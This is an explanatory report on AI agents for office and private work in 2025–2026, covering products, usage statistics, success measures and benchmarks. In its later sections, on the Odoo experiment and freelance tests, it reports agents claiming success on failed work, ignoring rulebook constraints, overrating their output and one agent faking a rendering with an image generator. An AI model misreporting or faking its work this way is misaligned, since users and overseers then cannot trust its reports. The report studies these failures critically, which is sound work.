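Atlas's agent developed separately from Codex. In January 2025, before either company had released a command-line agent, OpenAI introduced Operator, which used websites much as a person does. The harness sends the model a picture of the screen, and the model replies with an action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing a word. The harness carries out the action and sends back a new picture. *From Chat to Action*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Panero, describes Operator as a bridge between language models and real-world interfaces. OpenAI later built the method into ChatGPT agent, which Willison remembered in January 2026 as "janky, experimental and mostly forgotten".

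This loop resembles a coding agent's, but each action usually achieves much less. In the first section's example, the coding agent put 40 receipts into a spreadsheet with nine tool calls. A screen-driven agent might need six actions for each receipt: opening the photograph, switching to the spreadsheet, entering the shop, the date and the total, and switching back. That would take 240 actions, each with a new picture for the model to interpret. If both agents get each action right 99% of the time and cannot correct mistakes, the coding agent finishes without an error about 91% of the time (0.99^9) and the screen-driven agent about 9% (0.99^240).

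The comparison overstates the coding agent's advantage. A mistake in the agent's program can spoil all 40 rows, while a wrong click may spoil only one. Most people would also find a program harder to check than a series of clicks they can watch. But the coding agent can rerun a corrected program in seconds, and its advantage grows with the number of receipts because the same program can process 40 or 4,000.

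An agent that clicks can work wherever a person can. A command line doesn't help much with booking theatre tickets if the theatre sells them only through its website and offers no connector. Offices have many such systems. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* lists internal dashboards, old company software and suppliers' portals as systems Claude can reach only through a browser.

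Products for non-programmers therefore combine the two methods, with the agent clicking to reach data and writing programs for repetitive work. To check a supplier's invoices, an agent might click through the supplier's portal to download them, write a program to compare them with the company's orders, and use a connector to draft an email asking the supplier a question.

Anthropic's products now have three ways of using a screen:

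- Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser and with their existing logins. This is convenient, but a website cannot easily tell the agent from its user.
- A separate browser inside the Cowork desktop app has its own tabs and logins, so the user can keep working in theirs. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* product page notes that people can also copy their login data into it.
- Computer use lets Claude see the screen and work in desktop programs that the user has allowed.

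Cowork has had computer use since 23 March 2026, according to *Claude Cowork Product Page* (2026), jc-aiwiki's unofficial summary of Anthropic's page. Anthropic began gradually offering it to business customers as a beta on 20 November. ChatGPT's desktop app also has a Computer Use function, which can click, type and move files in the background, along with a built-in browser and an extension for Chrome.

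### Office suites and other rivals

Microsoft and Google already owned the programs in which people write documents and fill in spreadsheets, and added their AI assistants, Copilot and Gemini, to them. Anthropic instead started with the agent and has been adding office programs to it. In September 2026, Anthropic let users create and edit documents and presentations in any conversation with Claude. In November it added more tools, including Claude Sheets, a spreadsheet that colleagues and Claude can edit together, and Claude Whiteboards, a shared board for planning (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Expands Claude Into Spreadsheets, Dashboards, And Collaborative Workplace Tools*, 2026). Claude can also join a video call as a visible participant, take notes and start on the work while people are still talking.

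With its own spreadsheet program, Anthropic can show users what an agent is doing to a spreadsheet, instead of handing back a finished file. But a company that has kept its accounts in Excel for twenty years is unlikely to move them to a beta product. How well Claude works with existing Microsoft and Google files probably matters more to most customers.

Microsoft and Google also have agents that are meant to act more independently, called Autopilot and Gemini Spark. In China, Alibaba's QoderWork, Tencent's WorkBuddy and Moonshot AI's Kimi Work handle office tasks. This competition may threaten smaller companies more. Nolan noted in a report on Cowork's launch that its first functions, such as sorting files and extracting data from them, overlapped with the products of dozens of start-ups.

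### Agents for private life

Anthropic and OpenAI designed and priced Cowork and ChatGPT Work for work, although both can also plan a holiday or sort family photographs. Cherny told Nolan that Anthropic builds consumer products but that "the focus is enterprise." An office worker typically gives the agent a defined task and gets a document back, whereas the products for private life are more like a personal assistant who monitors things for the user.

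OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, made this idea popular among enthusiasts early in 2026. People run it on their own computers and send it instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It takes much more work to use than a commercial app, because users have to install it, choose a model and decide for themselves what it can access.

Meta brought a personal agent to a mass audience in September with its Muse app. Later that month, OpenAI responded with dots, agents that handle ongoing responsibilities. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* finds the two products very similar and reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, accidentally called dots "Muse" in an interview. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists workplace tasks dots can do, such as scheduling meetings, arranging travel and finding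 faults in computer systems.

Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, with a browser and access to more than 4,000 apps through plugins. Users can also link a dot to their own computer. The dot can sign in to websites with saved passwords, which OpenAI says are never shown to the model. Users talk to it by chat or voice call, and can add new jobs to the same conversation.

When a dot has no task, it looks through the connected apps for something useful to do. In this state it can only read, and cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a $300 price cut on a television its user bought a few weeks earlier. The dot checks whether the shop refunds the difference and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user did not ask it to check television prices, whereas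 in Cowork even a scheduled task begins with an instruction.

Finding such savings requires broad access to a person's email, purchases and accounts. Anthropic has been more cautious with products for people's private lives. Its Personal Finance feature, in beta since November, lets individual subscribers in the United States link bank accounts, credit cards, loans and investments, see their balances and spending on one page, and ask Claude questions about them. Anthropic's announcement does not mention moving money.

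### What the main products offer in December 2026

The table lists what Anthropic and OpenAI have announced for their three main products. The entries for ChatGPT Work are based on its July launch terms.

| | Claude with Cowork | ChatGPT Work | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Reports, spreadsheets, presentations and other defined tasks | The same, plus websites and small web apps | Continuing responsibilities at home and at work |
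| Where it runs | Anthropic's cloud; on the user's computer in some existing business installations | OpenAI's cloud, or the user's computer through the desktop app | Its own computer in OpenAI's cloud |
| What it can reach | Chosen files, connected services, websites and, with computer use, desktop programs | Connected services and websites; on desktop, also local files and programs | Connected services and websites; the user's computer if they link it |
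| When it can start by itself | At scheduled times | At scheduled times or after an event | At any time, but only to read |
| Who can use it | Subscribers to any paid plan | Everyone on desktop; paying customers on web and mobile | Customers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans |

Anthropic says Cowork runs on Mac, Windows, the web, phones and in the Chrome side panel, with a Linux version in beta. Enterprise customers can use Cowork on the web and on phones only if their administrator has turned it on. OpenAI made dots available to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December and turned them on by default for Enterprise customers. In the same announcement, it extended them to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

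All three products come with subscriptions, but a subscription does not buy a fixed number of tasks. OpenAI counts usage of ChatGPT Work the same way as usage of Codex, so a complicated request uses up more of the customer's allowance than a simple one. Programmers are used to this system and have some idea of which jobs use the most, but someone who asks for a market study has little way of knowing beforehand how many steps the agent will need.

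## Who uses these products, for what, and with what success?

In June 2026, most Codex users were still programmers, but office workers were joining faster. People mostly use Codex and Claude Code to build and run software, and Cowork for the reports, checklists and slides common to almost any office job. How well the products work is much less certain. Anthropic's study of Claude Code used a model to assess sessions. By that assessment, about three in ten sessions showed firm evidence of success, and about nine in ten of the sessions that produced code were at least partly successful. Nearly all these numbers come from the companies that sell the products.

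### From half a million weekly users to 35 million

In early March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users, over three times as many as a month earlier. By 2 June it had more than 5 million, according to OpenAI's *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026). In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work and put Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app. Within days, the two products together passed 8 million weekly users, according to 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026) gives 10 million for 21 July, and IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) gives more than 35 million for the end of September. ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users by then, so the agents had about 3% as many.

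The later figures combine Codex and ChatGPT Work, so they don't show how many of the new users were programmers. The figures are also OpenAI's own and count weekly users rather than paying seats, as The Next Web points out. Someone who tries Work once in a week presumably counts as much as someone who uses it all day. Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI* that the company plans to merge ChatGPT's Chat and Work modes. The count may then become harder to interpret, because users may not know whether they are using an agent.

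Anthropic has disclosed about 40 million customers, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), but did not separate consumers from businesses. The number of people who use Cowork can't be worked out from that total. Anthropic's *How people are using Claude Cowork* (2026) sampled sessions from more than 600,000 organisations over three weeks in May, so at least that many organisations have used it.

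### Few users, a large share of the output

The study by Johnston and colleagues at OpenAI gives the most detailed picture of who uses Codex. It compares people on personal plans, people on business plans and OpenAI's own staff, using data up to 11 June 2026. Language models sorted the requests by task and the users by type of work, and the researchers did not read anyone's messages. Most of this sorting used samples: 3% of users to measure growth among different types of user, 4% for the mix of tasks, and 0.1% of individual accounts for the length of tasks.

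| | Individual accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | Fewer than 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who used a skill in the past week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Codex users who never ran two tasks at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The first row shows how many of the people who used Codex or ChatGPT used Codex. The second compares how much text the two products generated.

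The first two rows are consistent because Codex users generate much more text per person. Suppose there are 100 individual users who together generate 100 units of text. At most one of them uses Codex, and that person generates 16.5 units with it. The other 83.5 units come from ChatGPT and are spread over nearly everyone, or about 0.84 each. A Codex user therefore generates at least about 20 times as much text with Codex as the average person generates with ChatGPT. Much of the difference arises because agents' output includes commands and programs that the user may never read, so the user doesn't necessarily get 20 times as much value.

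The same gap appears within professions. Among lawyers at OpenAI's business customers, Codex generates 17.6% of output tokens, but the average lawyer gets only 1.9% of theirs from it, because most lawyers don't use it at all and a few use it heavily. For engineers, the figures are 88.3% and 26.8%. The study covers only OpenAI's products, so it probably understates how many people at these companies use some kind of agent. Some engineers who didn't use Codex may have used Claude Code or Cursor instead.

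### How can use grow 137-fold and stay below 1%?

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developers using Codex rose 137-fold on individual accounts and 189-fold on organisational accounts.

These numbers are compatible with the table because very few non-developers used Codex at the start. Of every 100,000 active individual users in June 2026, fewer than 1,000 used Codex. Developers were about 59% of Codex users on individual accounts, based on the sum of the study's detailed categories, so at most about 400 of the 1,000 were not developers. Dividing 400 by 137 gives a starting number of about three people in 100,000, if the total number of users stayed the same. In August 2025, Codex had no desktop app, and few people without programming experience had a reason to open it.

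Inside OpenAI, where almost everyone now uses Codex, the number of non-developers using it rose only 12-fold. More of them already used it at the start, which left less room for growth.

The method may also exaggerate the growth. Johnston and colleagues classified people by what they asked Codex to do in the 30 days before 11 June 2026, and applied those labels to earlier months. Someone who tried Codex in August 2025 and soon gave up made no requests in those 30 days, so they would have no label. If the study left such people out of the August count, that count is too low and the growth multiple is too high.

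Estimates of how many Codex users are office workers also differ. OpenAI's knowledge-work report of 2 June put knowledge workers at about 20% of users. The corresponding categories in the study from nine days later add up to about 30% of users on individual accounts and 26% on organisational ones. Growth over nine days could explain only a small part of the difference, so most of it probably comes from how users were classified.

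### Why OpenAI's lawyers use Codex and other lawyers mostly don't

In January 2026, OpenAI's engineers already did most of their AI work in Codex, while the company's legal and recruiting staff did almost none of theirs there. Codex's share of AI output tokens in legal and recruiting rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month.

These employees had the same kind of product as OpenAI's customers but much better conditions for using it. OpenAI trained them, set no usage limits and regularly asked for their feedback. Johnston and colleagues infer that access to files, managers' expectations and colleagues' skills matter as well as the model's quality. Their comparison supports this, although OpenAI's staff also differ from other office workers in ways that training can't reproduce. They chose to work for an AI company and can ask the people who built the tool for help.

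Heavy use of a product is also weaker evidence that it is useful when the users work for the company that makes it and wants them to use it. The median OpenAI lawyer's output tokens rose 13-fold between November 2025 and June 2026. We would need to know what happened to the contracts they worked on to say whether the lawyers got more done.

### Reports in Cowork, software in Codex

All three groups use Codex mostly for software work, which includes writing code, understanding old code, setting up computers, managing repositories and testing. Organisational users concentrate more on code itself, while OpenAI's staff also use Codex for research and business tasks.

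The knowledge workers often use Codex to write software too. According to OpenAI's knowledge-work report, 72% of them use it in a given week to make something like a memo, an image or a spreadsheet, and 46% use it to write code. One of the report's examples is Taiyo Inoue, a mathematics professor in California, who had Codex write programs that update assignments and calendars on his university's course website. He estimates that this saves him four to five hours a week. OpenAI chose the example, and the estimate is Inoue's own, but it shows why coding is hard to separate from office work, since a program was the easiest way for him to keep his course page up to date.

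Cowork's users ask for software less often. Anthropic had an automated system sort 1.2 million Cowork sessions from 11 to 31 May 2026 into 20 categories:

| Type of work | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Business processes and operations | 33.4% |
| Content creation and copywriting | 16.4% |
| Software development | 8.7% |
| Running and maintaining software systems | 7.0% |
| Research and intelligence | 6.4% |
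| Data analysis | 5.8% |
| Extracting information from documents | 4.1% |
| Sales | 4.0% |

Business operations include combining scattered updates into a report, making a checklist for new employees and reconciling spreadsheets. Anthropic calls the two largest categories "the work around the work". For example, a lawyer might have Cowork format and file documents but assess the case herself. Legal work itself made up only 1.3% of sessions. The largest category is so large partly because finance, marketing and human resources have no category of their own and mostly end up there.

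The Cowork figures can't be compared directly with the 46% of Codex's knowledge workers who write code. That figure counts people who did so at least once in a week, while Anthropic's counts sessions. If every Cowork user had ten sessions a week and half of them used one session to make a small program, software would account for only 5% of sessions. Cowork may also write a program to merge two spreadsheets, but a classifier that sorts sessions by purpose would label this business operations.

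We know less about private use. Anthropic's Cowork sample covers organisations, and about 5% of its sessions were personal. In its June Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) classed about 35% of conversations as personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. But these figures combine Cowork with ordinary chat, where people ask for recipes and sleep advice, so they don't show whether people give agents personal tasks such as household paperwork.

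### Are people handing over longer tasks?

OpenAI's figures suggest that people give Codex much longer jobs than they used to. In December 2025, 35.4% of individual users made at least one request that would take an experienced person an hour or more. In May 2026, 70.2% did. The share who asked for at least eight hours of work in one request rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

A small language model, GPT-5 mini, estimated these times by reading the requests. Johnston and colleagues checked its estimates on 1,000 problems from a programming competition and found a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest people. That is good enough to separate easy problems from hard ones. But competition problems are short and completely specified, so the check is little evidence of how well the model estimates the time needed for longer work, such as a day spent on a market study. OpenAI treats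 the thresholds as directional rather than exact. The sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data.

The measure also rises when people use Codex more often, even if their typical request stays the same. Suppose one request in a hundred is an eight-hour job. Someone who makes 10 requests a month has about a 10% chance of requesting at least one such job (1 − 0.99^10), and someone who makes 30 has a 26% chance. Part of the increase may therefore reflect heavier use. The study also doesn't show how many of the requested eight-hour jobs Codex finished correctly.

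People delegate more in a coding agent than in a chat window, even when they want the same result. In Anthropic's Economic Index, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. Claude Code users chose Anthropic's strongest models more often, but they also left more decisions to Claude than chat and Cowork users did with the same model.

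Running several jobs at once is still less common. OpenAI's knowledge-work report says that roughly half of Codex users ran more than one task at once at some point during the day. Johnston and colleagues found that only about a third of customers did so at any point in a week. They did not count tasks that overlapped for less than 30 seconds, which may explain some of the difference. Their figure is safer to use because they explain how they counted.

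### How often does a session succeed?

Neither OpenAI's study nor Anthropic's Cowork study measures how good the work was. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer, covering about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It includes only sessions in which a person and Claude exchanged messages, so it leaves out the considerable amount of work that runs automatically.

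Anthropic could not ask these people whether they got what they wanted, so it used a model to infer each person's goal from the session transcript and judge whether they had succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. The stricter measure, "verified success", also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a change saved to the repository that matched the task, or a message in which the user confirmed the result. Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal.

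| Sessions that added or changed code | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| People in software-related occupations | 34% | 89% |
| People in other occupations | 29% | 88% |

The two measures are too far apart for either to work as a simple success rate. The 34% figure probably understates how often programmers succeed, because someone who gets a working program and closes the window without comment leaves no hard evidence of success. But the 89% figure includes jobs that Claude only partly finished, and a partly finished job, such as a half-reconciled account, may be useless.

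The hard evidence of success can be wrong too. In METR's study, maintainers rejected roughly half the patches that had passed their tests, and a user may say "thanks, that works" before noticing a mistake, such as euros entered in a dollar column. Anthropic doesn't know whether people later used the code or threw it away. The measure would work even less well for Cowork, because office work rarely produces this kind of evidence.

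Over the seven months, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share for running and deploying software rose from 14% to 21%, and the share for data analysis and writing rose from about 10% to 20%. Better models may have left people with fewer faults to fix. But the total number of sessions grew, so the number of debugging sessions may still have risen. If the total doubled, 19% of the new total would be more sessions than 33% of the old one. Claude may also fix more of its own mistakes during sessions meant for building something, and these fixes wouldn't be counted as debugging because Anthropic gives each session only one label.

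### Knowing the task matters more than knowing how to program

The difference of five percentage points between programmers and other people is small. Each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven points of software workers, and managers did slightly better. Managers may be good at giving instructions, but Anthropic notes that they may just be more likely to tell Claude when they are satisfied, which counts as evidence of success.

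The difference between novices and everyone else was larger. Anthropic's model read the transcript of each session and rated the person's expertise on a five-point scale, partly by whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. Novices reached verified success 15% of the time, and people rated intermediate or better did so 28–33% of the time. Novices reached at least partial success 77% of the time, compared with 91–92% for the others. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, so people with a working knowledge of the task succeed nearly as often as experts.

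Expertise here means knowledge of the task. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because she tells Claude exactly which rules a program for reconciling accounts must follow, and notices when it mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month. A senior engineer asking his first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner.

This is plausible because, in a typical session, the person makes about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude makes about 80% of those about how to do it. Someone who can't write a loop in Python loses little if Claude writes it, but a person who doesn't know that foreign receipts need converting may never ask Claude to do it. When a session ran into trouble, novices also abandoned it without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

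Experts might choose easier or more suitable jobs. To reduce this problem, Anthropic compared sessions that matched on month, kind of work, subject, estimated value and the user's broad occupational group, and still found the gap.

A harder problem is that the ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. The expertise rating depends partly on what people ask Claude to verify. Someone who asks Claude to run the tests therefore looks more expert, and if the tests pass, they also count as hard evidence of success. Similarly, the expertise rating is lower if Claude often corrects the user, which may happen more in sessions that are going badly for other reasons. This overlap could explain some of the gap between novices and experts. A better test would measure people's knowledge before they start and have someone else judge the results.

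The comparison between occupations is also weakened by self-selection. An accountant who uses Claude Code has chosen a programmer's tool and probably likes computers more than most accountants do. Anthropic also had to guess people's occupations from their files and vocabulary, and could do so in only about 70% of sessions. The five-point gap shows that some people outside software get nearly as much out of Claude Code as programmers do, but a company that gave it to its whole accounts department might not see the same result.

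### Evidence that doesn't depend on the sellers

Surveys can cover what the transcripts leave out, but their respondents are also a selected group. Anthropic linked the survey answers of about 9,700 Claude users to their activity and found that over a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. About 30% of the respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers. Anthropic also excluded people with fewer than five sessions in the period, so people who had tried Claude and given up were unlikely to be included.

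Public code lets outsiders check some of the companies' claims. Anthropic cites evidence that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, which supports the claims of rapid growth among programmers. Baumann and colleagues (2026) collected real sessions from open-source developers in SWE-chat, a public dataset. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, users had to correct the agents a great deal, and the work often differed from that in standard tests. Open-source developers are also volunteers with unusual habits, but other researchers can read these sessions and dispute the classification.

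Demirer and colleagues (2026) studied successive generations of AI coding tools and found that large gains on individual tasks only partly carried over to final output, because people still had to do the later steps. For example, a programmer who writes a feature in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for someone to review it.

Among the cited studies of office work, the one with the strongest design is a field experiment by Dillon and colleagues (2025), in which some workers received an AI tool for email, meetings and writing. These workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but there was little evidence that they took on more or different tasks. The tool was an assistant inside office programs, so the result may not apply to agents like Cowork.

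## Does skill at coding carry over to other work?

Skill at coding carries over only partly to other work. An agent that can program can operate much of the software used for office work, and it does simple, clearly described office jobs well. It fails far more often when a job has many rules, when the facts are scattered across emails and old records, or when a client has to like the result. In February 2026, experts rated the best model's office documents at least as good as a professional's 74% of the time. In July, the best agent produced acceptable work on fewer than one in six freelance projects.

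### Why it might carry over

Companies keep their accounts, orders, calendars and customer records in software, and much of that software accepts commands from other programs. A coding agent can therefore work with it even if nobody has built a special tool. Knowledge work also includes meetings and phone calls, though Ivanov and colleagues say it takes place entirely in software. They also note that Anthropic renamed its Claude Code SDK, a kit for developers, the Agent SDK. Lambert wrote on Interconnects in September 2025 that models were already nearly flawless at scripts, websites and data analysis, and a lot of data analysis happens in offices.

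But being able to retrieve a company's records doesn't mean an agent knows what to do with them. It may write a correct query for last year's restaurant bills without knowing which ones are tax-deductible.

Coding might also help less directly. Training on code might improve a model's reasoning about other subjects, and a model might act more effectively by writing programs than by choosing from a list of tools. Researchers tested both ideas on models that are now old.

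### Does reading code improve a model's reasoning?

In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) trained 64 small models from scratch at the AI company Cohere. One was trained on 400 billion tokens of text with all the code removed. Another was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then 200 billion tokens of mostly text. The model that started with code scored 8.8% higher across 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary language, such as answering questions and completing sentences. A model that started with equal amounts of code and text scored 8.2% higher than the text-only model and also did better on general knowledge.

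These are relative gains. A model that got 50% of the answers right without code would get about 54% with it.

Too much code made the models worse. In a separate series of models, the best one for reasoning had 25% code in its training data and scored 3.4% higher than one with none. A model trained only on code scored 18.3% lower. General knowledge scores fell as the share of code rose, and were 31% lower at 75% code, presumably because the training data had less text containing facts.

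The largest of these models had 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. VentureBeat's *Code in pre-training data improves LLMs performance at non-coding tasks* reports that testing much larger models would have cost too much, though Aryabumi and colleagues expected the same result. The tests were also short questions, unlike a day's work in an accounts department. The study covers only the text used in the first stage of training, so it doesn't show how later reinforcement learning on software tasks affects performance at other work.

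### Is a program a better way to act?

The earlier comparison in which agents did better by writing Python comes from Wang, Chen and colleagues' *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024). They gave 17 models 82 tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing. Each model had the same tools but called them in three ways: by writing Python, by filling in JSON (a structured data format), or by writing text in a fixed form. The models had ten rounds to find each answer, which had to match the correct one exactly.

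The strongest model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks with Python, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer rounds with Python. Python was the best method, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models.

Suppose a traveller wants the cheapest of 20 hotels. An agent that calls one tool at a time has to request each price separately and keep track of all 20. A program can request the prices in a loop, store them and pick the lowest in a single action. When Wang and colleagues tested tasks that needed only one tool call, the three methods performed much more similarly, so most of the advantage of using code probably comes from combining steps.

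A model has to program well enough to benefit from acting through Python. The best open-source model in the comparison solved 13.4% of the tasks with Python and 15.9% with JSON. Models have since become much better programmers, so this obstacle has mostly gone. The experiment shows that writing programs is a good way for an agent to act. But because it compared ways of acting with the same model each time, it doesn't show whether a model that gets better at programming also gets better at other work, such as buying parts for a factory.

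### A fictional company in Odoo

Ivanov and colleagues tested something close to that in an experiment with orders for office chairs. They built a fictional company in Odoo, an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, the central software where a company records its orders, stock, purchases, production and staff. They filled the system with products, suppliers, price lists, parts lists and delivery times, which the agent had to explore from the command line. The agent ran on either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, at the highest reasoning setting.

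The 20 scenarios ranged from easy to very hard. Each came with an instruction, constraints and a rulebook, and required at least two decisions that affected each other. The program that checked the results ran separately, so the agent could not see the answers.

In the chair scenario, the company must keep its 25% margin without raising its list price. The agent has to decide who gets the chairs in stock, how many to build and where to buy the parts. Suppose the company charges $300 a chair, the most either customer's budget allows. To keep its margin, it can spend at most $225 on each chair. If a fast supplier brings the cost to $240, the company meets the deadline but its margin falls to 20%, and Odoo would record the purchase without showing a warning.

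The agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently scored above 80% on the ten easy scenarios, which included creating orders for one or two customers, choosing the cheapest supplier and issuing invoices. It had neither a purpose-built connector nor full documentation, so the result is good evidence that a coding agent can do simple office work in software it has to explore for itself.

Ivanov and colleagues then tested harder scenarios, with five or more decisions and five or more constraints. At first the agent still found plans that worked, though not the cheapest ones. As the scenarios got harder, it broke the constraints and increasingly failed to link its purchases to the orders they were for. GPT-5's business plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it made more mistakes in the commands it sent to Odoo and scored lower overall. Its weaker coding undermined sound business decisions,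 which is a small piece of evidence that coding skill matters in office work.

The experiment did not test people for comparison, so we can't tell whether an experienced purchasing clerk would have done much better. Ivanov and colleagues say that many of the hard scenarios would challenge a person who had no computer for the calculations.

### Choosing American suppliers by name

Some of the failures had little to do with how hard the calculation was. In one scenario, the company could order only from American suppliers. Odoo has a field for each supplier's country, but the agent wrote a program that looked for words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" in the supplier's name. The program would wrongly reject an Ohio firm called Miller Components and accept an English one called Northern Parts.

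The agent's program ran but did not do what the rule was for. The correct program would have been shorter, since it only had to compare the country field with "US", and the agent could have written it.

In another case, the agent had to write off circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed that water-damaged boards must be in a fridge, searched Odoo for a location called "Fridge" and found nothing. It concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away, although they were in the warehouse with all the others. The search worked properly, but an employee who had visited the warehouse would not have looked for a fridge.

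The agent also broke rules it had been given. It split up an employee's holiday although the rulebook required consecutive days. In some purchasing tasks, it looked up the required margins and delivery times and then ignored them.

### Why agents report success when they have failed

The supplier search shows why the agent in Odoo so often reported success when it had failed. Its program ran and Odoo accepted the orders, so nothing in the agent's record of the job suggested a problem. Odoo would have returned an error if the agent had misspelt the country field, but this mistake appeared only when the checking program examined the database.

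If Ivanov and colleagues are right that training on code taught the agent to treat a job as finished when the code runs without errors, a bad habit carries over to office work along with the skill. But other kinds of training, such as rewarding answers that please the user, could produce the same behaviour.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that newer models, tested as agents on freelance projects, also tend to overrate their own work. The non-profit therefore added a second agent that opens the finished files, compares them with the client's request and sends them back until it approves the work or the money runs out. The non-profit says this improves the results, which suggests that the first agent missed some mistakes because it didn't look for them.

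A second model can be too easily satisfied as well. The Center built an automatic judge and calibrated it on older models, so that it accepted about 3% of their projects, as human graders had. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automatic judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, people had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 projects it accepted. For Opus 4.8, the figure is at least 56%.

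In one GPT-5.5 project, for example, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. The agent made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake the picture that was supposed to come from it. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look at it to notice this, which is the kind of work that agents are still bad at.

### Four tests of office work and computer use

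Newer models do better than those in the Odoo experiment, but their scores depend heavily on the tasks in each test. Brand and Burnham's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) compared three tests of office and freelance work: OpenAI's GDPval, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, and the Remote Labor Index. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether agents can use a computer much as a person does.

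| Test | Example of a task | Who grades it | What counts as a pass | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Write a price quote for a customer of a medical equipment company | Experts | An expert prefers the AI's work to a professional's or calls it a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under EU law | An AI model with a list of criteria | The answer contains the required facts | 30% (February 2026) |
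| Remote Labor Index | Make a 3D model and five product animations of a set of earbuds | Trained people | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| OSWorld 2.0 | File an expense claim through an old web portal | Mostly automatic checks | Everything the task requires is right at the end | 20.6% (June 2026) |

GDPval covers 44 occupations with 1,320 tasks, which take a professional seven hours on average. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. Each task comes with clear instructions and all the necessary files, so the model never has to find out what the customer wants or ask a colleague for last year's prices. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model can do 74% of these people's jobs. Brand and Burnham also note that we don't know how much the experts judged the work as a paying customer would, and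 how much they went by appearance.

Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers devised the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents. Each takes only about two hours, but the best model in February, Opus 4.6, passed just 30%. The agent first has to find the relevant files among duplicates and other clients' projects, which probably explains part of the low score. The score is also low because the developers deliberately made the tasks harder for models, and because an answer has to contain the right facts. In GDPval, an answer only has to match one professional's work, which may itself have faults.

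The harness may also have lowered the models' scores on APEX-Agents. It gave them 79 tools, many of which only repackaged Python programs that the models could already use. Brand and Burnham suspect that the models would have scored higher with a coding harness such as Claude Code. If so, the February score understates what coding agents can do in these jobs. Companies have since replaced the models behind both scores.

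### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 real commissions. Mazeika and colleagues paid freelancers for the client's instructions, the files and the finished work from past projects, and added some projects they found elsewhere. The projects took people 29 hours on average, though half took less than 11.5 hours, and the typical price was $200. Three evaluators compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as a whole. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed lists of criteria, but switched to this overall judgment after finding that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

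When Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came out in October 2025, the best agent passed 2.5% of the projects. The paper reports that 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, some of them "child-like", and 35.7% were incomplete, such as videos that broke off early. A project could have several faults. The few successes mostly involved creating sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports and retrieving data.

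By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had passed 6.3% of projects, Opus 4.8 had passed 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 had passed 15.8%. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5. With 240 projects, Fable 5's score has a margin of error of nearly five points, giving a range of roughly 11–20%, so the rise from 2.5% is far too large to be due to chance.

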